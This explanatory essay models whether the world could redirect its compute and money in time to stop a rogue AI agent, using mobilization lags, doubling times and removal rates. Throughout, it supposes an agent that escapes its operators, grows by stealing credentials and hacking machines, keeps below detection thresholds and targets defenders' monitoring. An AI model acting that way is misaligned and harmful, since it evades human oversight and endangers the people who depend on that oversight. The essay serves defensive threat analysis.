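# Latent and mobilized resources: could the world bring its superior resources to bear before a rogue AI agent acts?

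## What latent and mobilized resources are, and why the delay between them matters

A rogue agent is an AI system that pursues its own aims against its operators' wishes and outside their control. Researchers on AI risk ask whether such an agent could gain enough computing power, money and influence to do catastrophic harm. The obvious reason to doubt it is that people and institutions own nearly all of the world's compute (the chips and data centres that run AI systems) and money, and employ nearly all of its experts. Their resources would be many thousands of times greater than those of an agent that had just escaped.

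Most of that wealth is already in use, though. Data centres run search engines and payment systems, and engineers build products. Latent resources are the compute, money, industry and expertise that could serve defence but now serve other uses. Mobilized resources are those already organised, equipped and authorised for defence, so defenders can use them at once. Suppose a defender owns a thousand times as much as an agent but has mobilized only one part in a thousand. On the first day, the two sides have equal usable resources. The defender's other 999 parts will probably decide the outcome, unless the agent can do decisive damage before the defender redirects them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the mobilization lag, which is the time from the start of a threat until redirected resources take effect.

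The young United States was an extreme case of a country with latent resources but few mobilized ones. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, by the defence analyst Todd Harrison (2026), recounts that the Continental Army numbered 48,000 at its wartime peak. In 1783 George Washington asked for a peacetime force of 2,631 regular soldiers, but in June 1784 Congress authorised only 80, 25 at Fort Pitt and 55 at West Point. The country still had its farms, forges and men of fighting age, but almost no army.

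### Knorr on power and potential

Military scholars had terms for this gap long before anyone applied them to AI. Klaus Knorr's *Military Power Potential*, an encyclopedia article from the late 1960s, divides a nation's military power into mobilized capabilities, which are forces ready for immediate use, and power potential, which is the nation's ability to produce more of them. Turning potential into forces takes time, and Knorr wrote that the resources add to usable strength only to the extent that the nation gets the opportunity to mobilize them. Many states before the atomic age never got that opportunity because their opponents overran them first, and Knorr thought a large nuclear war would leave no nation enough time.

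In both world wars, by contrast, the coalition with more manpower and industry won a war of attrition. Knorr did not treat this as proof, since generalship, surprise, morale and geography also affect who wins. The richer side in the Second World War also had some control over timing. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, the United States deliberately put off the most intense campaigns to give its latent industrial power, safe in a nearly impregnable homeland, time to take effect. A defender facing a rogue agent may not have that choice, because an agent that can stay hidden can also choose when to act, and it has good reason to act before the defender can mobilize its resources.

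Knorr named three determinants of potential: economic capacity, military motivation and administrative competence.

Economic capacity covers labour, factories, materials and skills, but Knorr did not equate it with the size of the economy. He wrote that in a crisis, the value of potential depends largely on how fast a nation can mobilize it. A country has more potential than an equally rich one if its resources are already closer to what its forces need, or if its workers and factories can switch tasks more easily. A population with many young men who have had military training adds more potential than an untrained one of the same size. Something similar should hold for defence against AI. A data centre that already runs large models can in principle run defensive ones on the same chips, whereas money must first be spent on hiring and procurement.

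Motivation is a society's willingness to give up other things for defence. Knorr observed that a peaceful nation may do very little until a provocation crosses some high threshold, and then mobilize on a large scale. If an agent kept each of its actions below that threshold, even an enormously rich opponent might never mobilize.

Administrative competence is how efficiently bureaucracies turn money and people into working forces, including how quickly they make and carry out decisions. Knorr thought even a one-year lag could matter because major weapon systems take years to develop.

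Analysts can count factories or chips, but Knorr conceded that motivation and administrative competence are hard to measure, so a figure for the world's latent compute or money captures at best one of his three determinants. Harrison lists four foundations of what he calls "the readiness to get ready": economic strength, workforce capacity, industrial capacity and political will. Any one of them can become the bottleneck, and abundance in the other three then does not help much. In past American mobilizations, the army drafted men much faster than industry could equip them, and some recruits in the Second World War trained with sticks instead of guns. Harrison also describes mobilization as a contest in which each side tries to disrupt the other's build-up while it hurries its own. A defender would be exposed to such disruption if it organised its response over networks that a rogue agent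 could reach.

### Why wealth and readiness come apart

*Wealth and Power*, a chapter of John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), distinguishes latent power from military power much as Knorr does. Latent power consists of the social and economic ingredients of military force, chiefly wealth and population, while military power is the army and the air and naval forces that support it. Mearsheimer argues that a state's effective power depends on its military forces and how they compare with those of its rivals.

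He gives three reasons why the two diverge. States turn different shares of their wealth into military forces. Some also do this more efficiently than others, which is why the Soviet Union built 2.2 times as many tanks as a much richer Germany between 1941 and 1945. Finally, states buy different kinds of forces, and some are of little use against a particular opponent.

Nineteenth-century Britain shows how far latent resources can exceed mobilized ones. Between 1840 and 1860 it held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, by Mearsheimer's index of industrial output and energy use, while second-placed France never held more than 16 percent. Yet Britain spent a smaller share of its wealth on defence than any rival and never built an army that could threaten the continent. Mearsheimer attributes this to geography rather than negligence. The Channel made a large army hard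 to use for attack and unnecessary for defence at home, so more spending would have bought little. The same reasoning may explain why the world keeps few resources ready against rogue AI agents. Low readiness can be a sensible response to past threats and still leave the defender as exposed to a new one as negligence would.

Mearsheimer also warns against judging what a state can redirect by its total wealth rather than its "mobilizable wealth", the part available for building forces. Britain and Russia had similar national products for much of the century before 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, so the state could not spend it on guns. Much of the world's compute is probably also hard to redirect, because hospitals, banks and power grids depend on it from hour to hour. A government that seized it all for defence would cause some of the damage it feared from the agent.

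Nicholas Kitchen (2026) takes the objection further in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He argues that resources are not power and that most of them have "very limited convertibility" from one use to another. When Nigeria's statisticians revised their method in 2014, the country's measured GDP rose by 89 percent, but no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. Similarly, a thousand-to-one ratio between the world's compute and an agent's is a weak guide to who would prevail, unless someone can say which chips would do what, and when.

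Mobilizing in time improves the richer side's odds a good deal, but even a larger force already in the field can lose. In June 1812 Napoleon sent 449,000 men against front-line Russian armies of 211,000, and within six months the Russians had destroyed his army. Mearsheimer attributes the Russian victory to weather, disease and a strategy of retreat.

### Drexler's AI services and the prepared world

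K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that a world rich in AI could withstand a rogue agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single mind with goals. An AI service performs a bounded task on request and has no lasting aims of its own. Machine translation is one of his main examples. A translation system may draw on a superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its only task is to turn one text into another.

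Drexler expected developers to reach general intelligence by combining many such services, including some that develop new services. AI research would then accelerate without any single program rewriting itself. He thought dangerous agents would still be possible, and he accepted that the same services could help people build them. But a dangerous agent would arrive in a world that already had AI of comparable ability in far greater quantity.

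Drexler distinguished "supercapabilities" from "superpowers", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described superpowers in fields such as hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation, and said an agent has one only if its abilities in the field substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler pointed out that whether an agent meets this test depends on its surroundings. An agent could hack far better than anyone alive today, which would be a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if its opponents had equally good systems and many more of them.

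The claim about rogue agents comes in a short section headed "Unaligned superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability" ("unaligned" here means that the agents do not share human values). The world that Drexler says need not fall is a "well-prepared world, able to deploy extensive, superintelligent-level security resources", and the takeover it resists is a "subsequent" one. He then lists what preparation would involve:

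1. AI systems compete in design exercises, in which a "red team" invents attacks and a "blue team" invents defences. The simulations favour the attackers in quality and give the defenders a very large advantage in quantity.
2. Defenders deploy the resulting security services in anticipation, with more than adequate hardware.
3. Surveillance continually sets an upper limit on the physical capabilities that untrustworthy actors could have.
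4. Security measures continually forestall the threats that surveillance reveals.

In Drexler's prepared world, defenses are designed and deployed before the rogue agent appears. He calls this preparation "unopposed", and the defenders' advantage in quantity consists of resources they have already deployed. His prepared world therefore relies on standing capacity, which is defensive capacity that people maintain before any threat appears, and its defenders have already gone through most of the mobilization lag. A world with the same wealth and the same AI services, all of them used for translation, drug design and advertising, would have only latent resources when the agent appeared. Drexler's argument does not show that this second world would be safe, and he does not estimate how long it would take to become as prepared as the first.

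Drexler assumes that, given AI this powerful, people could mobilize enormous resources for goals as important as survival. This assumption is about economic capacity. He sets aside questions of human perceptions, preferences and opportunities, which include most of what Knorr meant by motivation, and he calls his account an abstract sketch, not a map. He therefore claims only that a rogue agent need not win if powerful services come before dangerous agents and people use the interval to build defences.

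Drexler's later retrospective on two years of essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the core of this view but requires less preparation. He describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct. Competing AI systems propose plans, humans choose among them with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. AI also expands what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale, which would allow rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems. He therefore thinks a "late pivot" to defence is feasible. Governments could go on competing while a few analysts drew up contingency plans, and leaders who had never asked for the plans could adopt them once events forced a decision.

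That passage is about rivalry between states, but the mechanism would also apply to a rogue agent. It is weaker preparation than the 2019 version because it relies on ready plans instead of hardware already in place. Ready plans save time on deciding, and greater implementation capacity saves time on building, but neither helps anyone notice the agent. It is also unclear whether the gain in speed favours the defender, since an agent could use the same technology to build faster too.

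### The three parts of the mobilization lag

"How long would it take?" is really three questions, and a defender can do well on two of them and still lose.

| Part of the lag | Runs from | Until | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | the start of the threat | someone able to act recognises it | Does anyone know? |
| Decision time | recognition | a body with authority orders a response | Will those in charge act? |
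| Conversion time | the order | redirected resources produce usable defence | How soon do the resources work? |

Economists have used a very similar division since 1948, when Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* split the delay in responding to a recession or boom into the lag before recognition, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and effect. Friedman includes administrative chores such as printing new tax forms in the lag before action, whereas here they count as conversion time. He noticed that automatic responses have no recognition lag. When workers lose their jobs, tax receipts fall and benefit payments rise without any official diagnosing a recession. A security system that blocks an intrusion without waiting for a human works on the same principle.

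Friedman also suspected that the quickest measures to take are the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds quickly, but he expected the effects to take the longest to appear. Public spending is slow to organise but employs people almost as soon as it starts. He called this conjecture, and nobody has shown that it holds for defence against AI, but it is a good reason not to judge a response by how fast someone can order it. A response that comes too late may also do harm. Friedman feared that a stimulus delayed until after the recovery would only add another disturbance to the economy.

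The history of surprise attacks suggests that governments can detect the signs of an attack and still be slow to respond, which is why detection time and decision time need to be distinguished. Richard Betts's *Surprise Attack* examines Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and finds that the victims missed repeated chances to react to unmistakable warnings. It argues that such attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. If the pattern carries over to rogue AI agents, money spent on detecting them could leave most of the lag unchanged.

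Public health officials already time the stages of their response separately. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (2026), a study of outbreak control in Cambodia, describes a target under which health workers should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification, for a total of fifteen days. These stages do not match the three parts of the mobilization lag exactly, because notifying an authority is not the same as getting it to issue an order. But timing each stage lets a health ministry that takes forty days find out which stages caused the delay.

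## Calculating whether the defence arrives in time

Whether the mobilization lag is short enough depends on how much the agent grows in the meantime, and the calculation needs only school algebra. The examples use illustrative numbers for agents and their opponents to show how the quantities depend on one another. These numbers are not estimates of any real agent.

### The formula

Suppose an agent starts with resources *a* and doubles them every *T* weeks, so *T* is its doubling time. It has 2*a* after one doubling, 4*a* after two and 8*a* after three. After *n* doublings it has *a* × 2ⁿ. The defender owns *D* in total and has mobilized a share *m* of it, so *mD* is ready for use at once. The agent matches the mobilized defence when

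*a* × 2ⁿ = *mD*, or 2ⁿ = *mD*/*a*.

The *n* that solves this is log₂(*mD*/*a*), the base-2 logarithm, which is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach *mD*/*a*. For example, log₂(8) is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each doubling takes a time *T*, so

time to match the mobilized defence = *T* × log₂(*mD*/*a*).

Call the mobilization lag *L*. The agent draws level before the redirected resources take effect if the time above is shorter than *L*. Dividing *L* by the logarithm gives the critical doubling time:

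critical doubling time = *L* / log₂(*mD*/*a*).

An agent that doubles faster than this overtakes the mobilized defence before the lag ends.

Both clocks start when the threat starts, so the defence's lag includes the weeks before anyone notices the agent. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) measures time similarly for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Its "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, alerting every participating machine and starting to block it. A week saved on any part of the lag helps the defence equally.

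### A worked example

Suppose the agent starts with one millionth of the defender's resources, and the defender has mobilized 1 percent of them. The mobilized resources are then 10,000 times the agent's, so the agent needs about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000) to match them. To match everything the defender owns, it needs about 19.9 (log₂ 1,000,000).

Leaving 99 percent of its resources latent therefore shortens the defender's lead by only 6.6 doublings. That is 6.6 weeks if the agent doubles weekly and 6.6 months if it doubles monthly.

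Suppose the mobilization lag is 26 weeks. The critical doubling time is then 26 / 13.3, or about two weeks. An agent that doubles weekly matches the mobilized defence about halfway through the lag. An agent that doubles monthly needs more than thirteen months, and by then the redirected resources have been in use for seven months.

The critical doubling time depends only logarithmically on the defender's resources, so it is not very sensitive to errors in estimating them. Correcting a tenfold overestimate of those resources removes 3.3 doublings and raises the critical doubling time from 2.0 weeks to 2.6, whereas a tenfold error in the lag changes it tenfold. A rough figure for the world's compute or money is therefore enough, but the lag and the doubling time need more careful estimates.

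Epidemiologists faced the same calculation in early 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days until restrictions slowed their growth. They calculated that even doubling local hospital capacity, an immense effort, would delay the shortage of beds by only three days.

They also pointed out that observers can estimate a doubling time from incomplete data. If tests detect a constant share of infections, the count is too low but grows at the same rate as the infections. Investigators who could see only a tenth of an agent's accounts and machines could still measure how fast it was growing, if that share stayed constant. If the agent got better at hiding, it would appear to grow more slowly than it really did.

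### What a delay costs

During a month's delay, an agent that doubles monthly grows twofold, while one that doubles weekly goes through about 4.3 doublings and grows about twentyfold. Postponing a committee meeting by a month could therefore be disastrous with the faster agent, even if it would only be a nuisance with the slower one.

*Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rule in generations of infection. If each patient infects *R* others, delaying the response by *k* generations makes the outbreak *R*ᵏ times as large when the response begins. With *R* = 3, a delay of three generations means 27 times as many cases. The multiple is the same whenever the delay occurs, but a delay late in an outbreak adds many more cases because it multiplies a larger number of cases.

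Pellis and colleagues found that restrictions typically took about nine days, or three doublings, to show up in the case counts. In Britain, confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold in the nine days after the government first told people with symptoms to isolate. Part of that rise came from infections that predated the advice, but officials could not tell how much until the nine days were over.

Moore and colleagues' worm simulations illustrate the formula's proportions. They assumed every machine on the Internet could block the worm as soon as it received a description of the worm's code. To keep a worm that probed 100 addresses per second from infecting more than 10 percent of vulnerable machines, the system had to react within 18 minutes. For a worm ten times as fast, the limit was about 2 minutes.

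Simulations by Moore and colleagues also show why an average doubling time can mislead. A worm that happens to find several vulnerable machines early spreads faster than the average from then on. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code-Red, which spread across the Internet in July 2001, infections reached an average of 55 percent of vulnerable machines after four hours, and 80 percent at the 95th percentile. They therefore judged their defences against the 95th percentile, since a system built for the average case would fail regularly. A defender against a rogue agent has the same reason to plan for a doubling time somewhat shorter than the best estimate.

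### Limits on what the agent can take

In the worked example, an agent that doubled weekly would own 67 times the defender's entire wealth by week 26. This is absurd, so weekly doubling has to stop at some point. An agent that spreads by hacking can take only the machines it can break into, and one that earns money can earn only what its customers will pay.

Worms also run out of targets. In the standard model that Moore and colleagues used, growth is proportional to *i*(1 − *i*), where *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines. While *i* is small, 1 − *i* is almost 1 and growth is exponential. As *i* approaches 1, almost nothing is left to infect and growth stops. The infected share therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

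If *K* is the most the agent could ever hold, the number of doubling times it needs to match the mobilized defence becomes

log₂[(*K*/*a* − 1) / (*K*/*mD* − 1)],

where the doubling time is the one at the start, before targets become scarce. With a ceiling of 10 percent of *D*, the agent in the worked example needs 13.4 doubling times instead of 13.3. With a ceiling of 2 percent, only twice the mobilized defence, it needs 14.3. With a ceiling of half a percent, it never draws level. A ceiling well above the mobilized defence is thus almost no help during the lag, while one below it settles the question of parity.

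Defenders can act in advance to reduce the number of machines a rogue agent could take over. Drexler noted in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute that some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. An agent that relies on software flaws might be unable to take over machines that run these systems, though perhaps one that tricks an employee into handing over a password still could.

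### Mobilization in stages

The basic formula treats the defence as fixed at *mD* until the lag ends, when everything else arrives at once. Real mobilization is more gradual, and even small early increases help the defender substantially. Going from 1 percent mobilized to 2 percent doubles the usable defence, so the agent needs one more doubling to match it, just as it would if mobilization went from 50 percent to 100 percent.

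Suppose the defender in the worked example adds one percentage point of *D* every week from the first day. An agent that doubles weekly then draws level after about 17.5 weeks instead of 13.3. By then the defender has mobilized only 18.5 percent of *D*. A defender that spends those weeks preparing a single perfect response gains nothing until the response is ready. But the defender can start on the first day only if somebody has already noticed the agent, and there is usually no mobilization during the detection time.

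### Resources taken from the defender

If an agent grows by stealing compute or money only from the mobilized defence, it matches the defence when it holds half of what the defence started with, after 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3. If it steals only latent resources, it still needs 13.3 doublings to match the mobilized defence. At that point it holds 1 percent of *D*, so the defender can still redirect almost as much as before.

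Theft therefore changes the totals by one doubling at most. Which resources the agent takes is probably the bigger danger. Losing a few servers that run the defender's monitoring or carry its orders could lengthen the lag by weeks, even though they are a negligible share of *D*.

### The removal rate

In practice, the mobilized defence would shut down the agent's machines, freeze its accounts and revoke its passwords as soon as it found them, which the calculation so far leaves out. The removal rate is the share of the agent's resources that defenders shut down or recover per unit of time.

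Suppose an agent would double every week if left alone, and defenders remove a share *r* of its resources at the end of each week. Its weekly growth factor is then 2(1 − *r*), and it shrinks if *r* is above one half. For an agent that would otherwise multiply its resources by *G* in each period, the condition for shrinking is

*r* > 1 − 1/*G*.

Contreras and colleagues derive the same expression for epidemics. Restrictions have to prevent at least 1 − 1/*R* of transmission to stop exponential growth, and weaker ones only slow it. An agent that doubles monthly is much easier to shrink, because defenders can offset its growth by removing half of its resources per month, or about 15 percent per week.

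| Share removed each week (illustrative) | Weekly growth factor | Doubling time | Time to match the mobilized defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1 week | 13.3 weeks |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.7 weeks | 22.7 weeks |
| 40% | 1.2 | 3.8 weeks | 50.5 weeks |
| 50% | 1.0 | no growth | never |
| 60% | 0.8 | halves every 3.1 weeks | never |

Standing capacity that could never defeat an agent alone could still slow it enough for redirected resources to arrive before parity. With a lag of 26 weeks, this would require removing about 29 percent per week from the start. The redirected resources must then push the removal rate above the threshold, because an agent that keeps growing will eventually overtake a defence of any fixed size unless it hits a ceiling first.

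Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, break the growth rate into parts that researchers could in principle measure. They consider a population of *N* AI agents, each of which tries to add more by, for example, stealing login credentials or breaking into a computer and installing another copy. An attempt takes a time *τ* and succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds *κ* agents on average, and over the same time the population loses a share *μ* to shutdowns, expired credentials and exhausted budgets. The population therefore changes at the rate

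*N*(*κq* − *μ*)/*τ*.

It grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*. Here too, additions have to outpace removals, and the population's size makes no difference.

Size does matter once the agents collaborate. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group is more likely to succeed because its members can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find. This creates a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to break even, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4 percent, but a group of more than about 463 succeeds often enough to grow. The starting amount *a* would then determine whether the agent grew at all, as well as how many doublings it needed.

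They call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. Data on large groups of agents doing tasks related to cybersecurity would be most useful, but they are scarce. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents. The model also has no limit on resources and a constant loss rate, although a larger population might be easier to notice.

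### When removal cannot keep up

A constant removal *rate* requires defenders to remove more as the agent grows, but a security team with a fixed number of staff has a fixed *capacity*. Suppose defenders can remove at most 0.01 percent of *D* each week, and the agent doubles weekly between removals. They can eliminate the agent if it holds less than that amount when they begin, but if it holds more, it gains more each week than they can remove and keeps growing. The agent in the worked example passes this point after 6.6 weeks, when it is still only one hundredth the size of the mobilized defence.

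Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, found a tipping point of this kind in a model of Germany. They simulated about 4,000 infections arriving from abroad, most of them within a week. Contact tracers who could handle 718 new cases per day contained the outbreak, but with a limit of 470 they fell behind and it accelerated. In another simulation, people's contacts increased a little, and cases rose so slowly that steep growth began only after about day 100. Defenders who saw an agent growing slowly under partial control could likewise be heading for steep growth without knowing it.

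The defence can also fail abruptly. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* models an outbreak that testing and tracing suppress if each patient would otherwise infect 2.3 others. If each would infect 2.7, testing and tracing fall just short, cases rise slowly until they reach the limit on tests, and about half the population eventually catches the disease. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a similar problem in cybersecurity. Unpatched software flaws form a queue, and a flaw leaves it when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. As the queue lengthens, defenders spread the same effort over more flaws while attackers have more targets. Even if automation speeds up both sides equally, successful attacks can increase more than proportionally.

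One way around the limit is a remedy that works on every copy at once. Moore and colleagues compared two ways of blocking Code-Red. Blacklisting the address of each infected machine contained the worm only if the system reacted within 20 minutes. Filtering out all traffic that carried the worm's code worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, because a single description of the code blocked every copy. They added that a worm that kept rewriting its own code would largely cancel this advantage. A capable AI agent could presumably do the same.

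Defenders also act on old information. If an agent doubles in size every week, a team with four-week-old figures faces an agent sixteen times as large as the figures show. *The tipping effect of delayed interventions on the evolution of COVID-19 incidence* (2021) models restrictions that respond to case numbers after a delay. Successive waves of infection shrink if the delay is less than about eight days and grow if it is longer. With more recent data, a lighter response can work better. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the delay in measuring cases from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 percent and the average level of restrictions by 6.7 percent.

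### Why parity may be the wrong threshold

Matching the mobilized defence is a convenient milestone, but nothing has to happen when an agent reaches it. An agent that reaches it on the last day of the lag holds 1 percent of *D*, and the next day it faces all of *D*, a hundred times what it holds.

On the other hand, an agent may do lasting harm with much less than parity. Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines, fewer than one in ten thousand of the Internet's possible addresses, and Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that recovering from it and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion. The harm was not lasting, since the world recovered, but the worm had no plan and chose its targets at random.

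Attackers also have an advantage when they need only one way in and defenders have to cover them all. Moore and colleagues simulated a defence in which the 100 best-connected Internet providers, covering 99.7 percent of the routes between networks, filtered out a worm. However quickly the providers reacted, a worm that sent 100 probes per second still reached at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines, because it kept spreading along the few unfiltered routes. If each unit of an agent's resources ties up ten units of defence, the agent needs 3.3 fewer doublings of its resources to hold out against the defenders.

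Other aims require far more than parity. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", one great enough for complete world domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain such an advantage by economic growth alone. An agent on that path would have to outgrow nearly everything the defender owns, mobilized or not. It would also have to stop its opponents from taking back its data centres and power supplies, which are harder to hide than stolen passwords.

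The formula can accommodate any of these thresholds. One simply replaces *mD* with the amount the agent needs for its purpose.

| What the agent needs (illustrative) | Doublings from one millionth of *D* | Critical doubling time for a 26-week lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of *D* | 6.6 | 3.9 weeks |
| 1% of *D* (parity with the mobilized defence) | 13.3 | 2.0 weeks |
| 10% of *D* | 16.6 | 1.6 weeks |
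| all of *D* | 19.9 | 1.3 weeks |

The amounts differ by a factor of 10,000, but the critical doubling times differ only by a factor of three. With a 26-week lag, an agent that doubled every week would pass all of these thresholds in time unless a ceiling or removal stopped it. An agent that doubled every two months would pass none of them. Disagreement about how much an agent needs matters mainly if its doubling time is between about nine days and four weeks.

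## Estimating how much compute, money and expertise could be redirected

Rough public figures are good enough for estimating the world's total resources. Estimating how soon each part could be redirected needs more care, because that largely determines the conversion time.

### The world's AI compute in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, publishes detailed counts of AI chips in an open database called *AI Chip Sales*. *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in "H100-equivalents". The number of H100-equivalents in a stock of chips is the peak number of 8-bit calculations the stock can perform per second, divided by the figure for one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

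Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of 2026. The same entry estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so counting raw calculations understates how many defensive agents the newer chips could run.

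This growth continues during the mobilization lag, but it gives the defender limited help. At 2.6-fold per year, the stock grows by about 60 percent in 26 weeks, and most of the new chips already have buyers waiting.

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A few company boards and the US government could therefore redirect most of it, which should be easier than getting thousands of owners to agree.

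Owners are often not the users, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the five leading American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

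These add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million. The other 62 percent went to selecting advertisements and posts for social media feeds, running smaller developers' models, generating images and video, and doing scientific work, among other things.

The split of compute between research and serving users is less certain. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. At Anthropic, research and training used most of the compute budget in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Company filings add little detail. Nvidia's annual report discloses only that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud services, and Epoch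 AI infers that this was OpenAI.

### How soon each part could change its use

If all five developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, about 3 million H100-equivalents were being used for research at the end of 2025. The table below gives rough estimates of how long it would take to switch the hardware to a new use. These times don't include the work needed to get a useful result from it.

| Compute | Size at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Time to change use | Main obstacle |
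|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs at the five developers | about 3 million | hours to days | lost research |
| The same developers' services to users | about 3 million | hours to weeks | customers lose access |
| Everything else that was running | about 10 million | days to months | contracts and essential services |
| Chips sold but not yet running | 4 to 8 million | weeks to months | installation |
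| Consumer devices | small in practice | days to weeks | volunteers and suitable tasks |
| Data centres not yet built | several million at the largest sites | one to four years | construction |

Research jobs are the first source of compute to redirect because a company can stop them without outside approval. Engineers save the state of a large training run at intervals and can resume it later, and interrupting an experiment only delays it.

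This quickly available part also helps the defender more than its size suggests. In the worked example, defenders have mobilized 1 percent of the world's compute. Adding the research jobs would bring this to about 20 percent, and the agent would need 4.3 more doublings to match it. Redirecting every other running chip in the world would add only 2.3 more. A defender who could persuade five companies to pause their research would therefore get most of the compute benefit of total mobilization.

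Rented capacity is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, in OpenAI's case mostly on long contracts. Some of the chips that run their models serve the cloud companies' own products, and Epoch AI notes that the developers may be unable to reassign these chips to research. Owners can't always use their chips freely either. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that this makes much of Google's compute unavailable to its own AI laboratory.

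Contracts can also move compute quickly when both sides want to. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now part of SpaceX). Renting it and part of a second site would cost up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 had been running since 2024, so nobody had to build anything. A defender could presumably get capacity the same way, but it would displace another customer.

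There is little idle capacity to use instead. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their maximum power on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Some of this unused capacity could be redirected, but it is scattered over many sites, and chips under repair cannot run anything.

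Chips that have reached a data centre but are not yet running could help within a few months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year.

New data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Their capacity can arrive suddenly. In Epoch AI's site records, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had no running compute in February 2025 and still had none on 8 September, but had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by 19 October. Meta's Hyperion site had none in December 2024, and its projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents are not due until January 2028. With a 26-week lag, it would be far too late to order a new site, but speeding up a nearly finished one might add a large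 block of compute in time.

### What two emergency computing efforts produced in 2020

Folding@home divides simulations of protein movements into small jobs and sends them to volunteers' computers. Before the pandemic it had about 30,000 active participants. At the end of February 2020 it announced that it would simulate the proteins of the new coronavirus, and by the end of March about 700,000 people had joined. Participation doubled roughly every week, the same rate as the faster of the two hypothetical agents. By mid-April the network had a nominal speed of 2.4 exaflops, or 2.4 billion billion calculations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

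Many of the new volunteers' computers sat idle in March because the project's servers could not hand out jobs fast enough and its scientists had not prepared enough of them. Technology companies lent servers to help. The network then simulated a tenth of a second of protein motion, a very large amount for this field, and the scientists found more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might attach. They released their first results in June 2020. The network also ran calculations for COVID Moonshot, an open collaboration to design an antiviral drug. When the collaboration published its main results in 2023, it had not yet brought a drug to clinical trials.

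Consumer devices now matter much less as a reserve of compute. Folding@home was the largest volunteer computing effort in history, but about 36,000 H100s could in theory match its peak in single-precision arithmetic, which its simulations mostly use. That many H100s would be about 0.2 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025.

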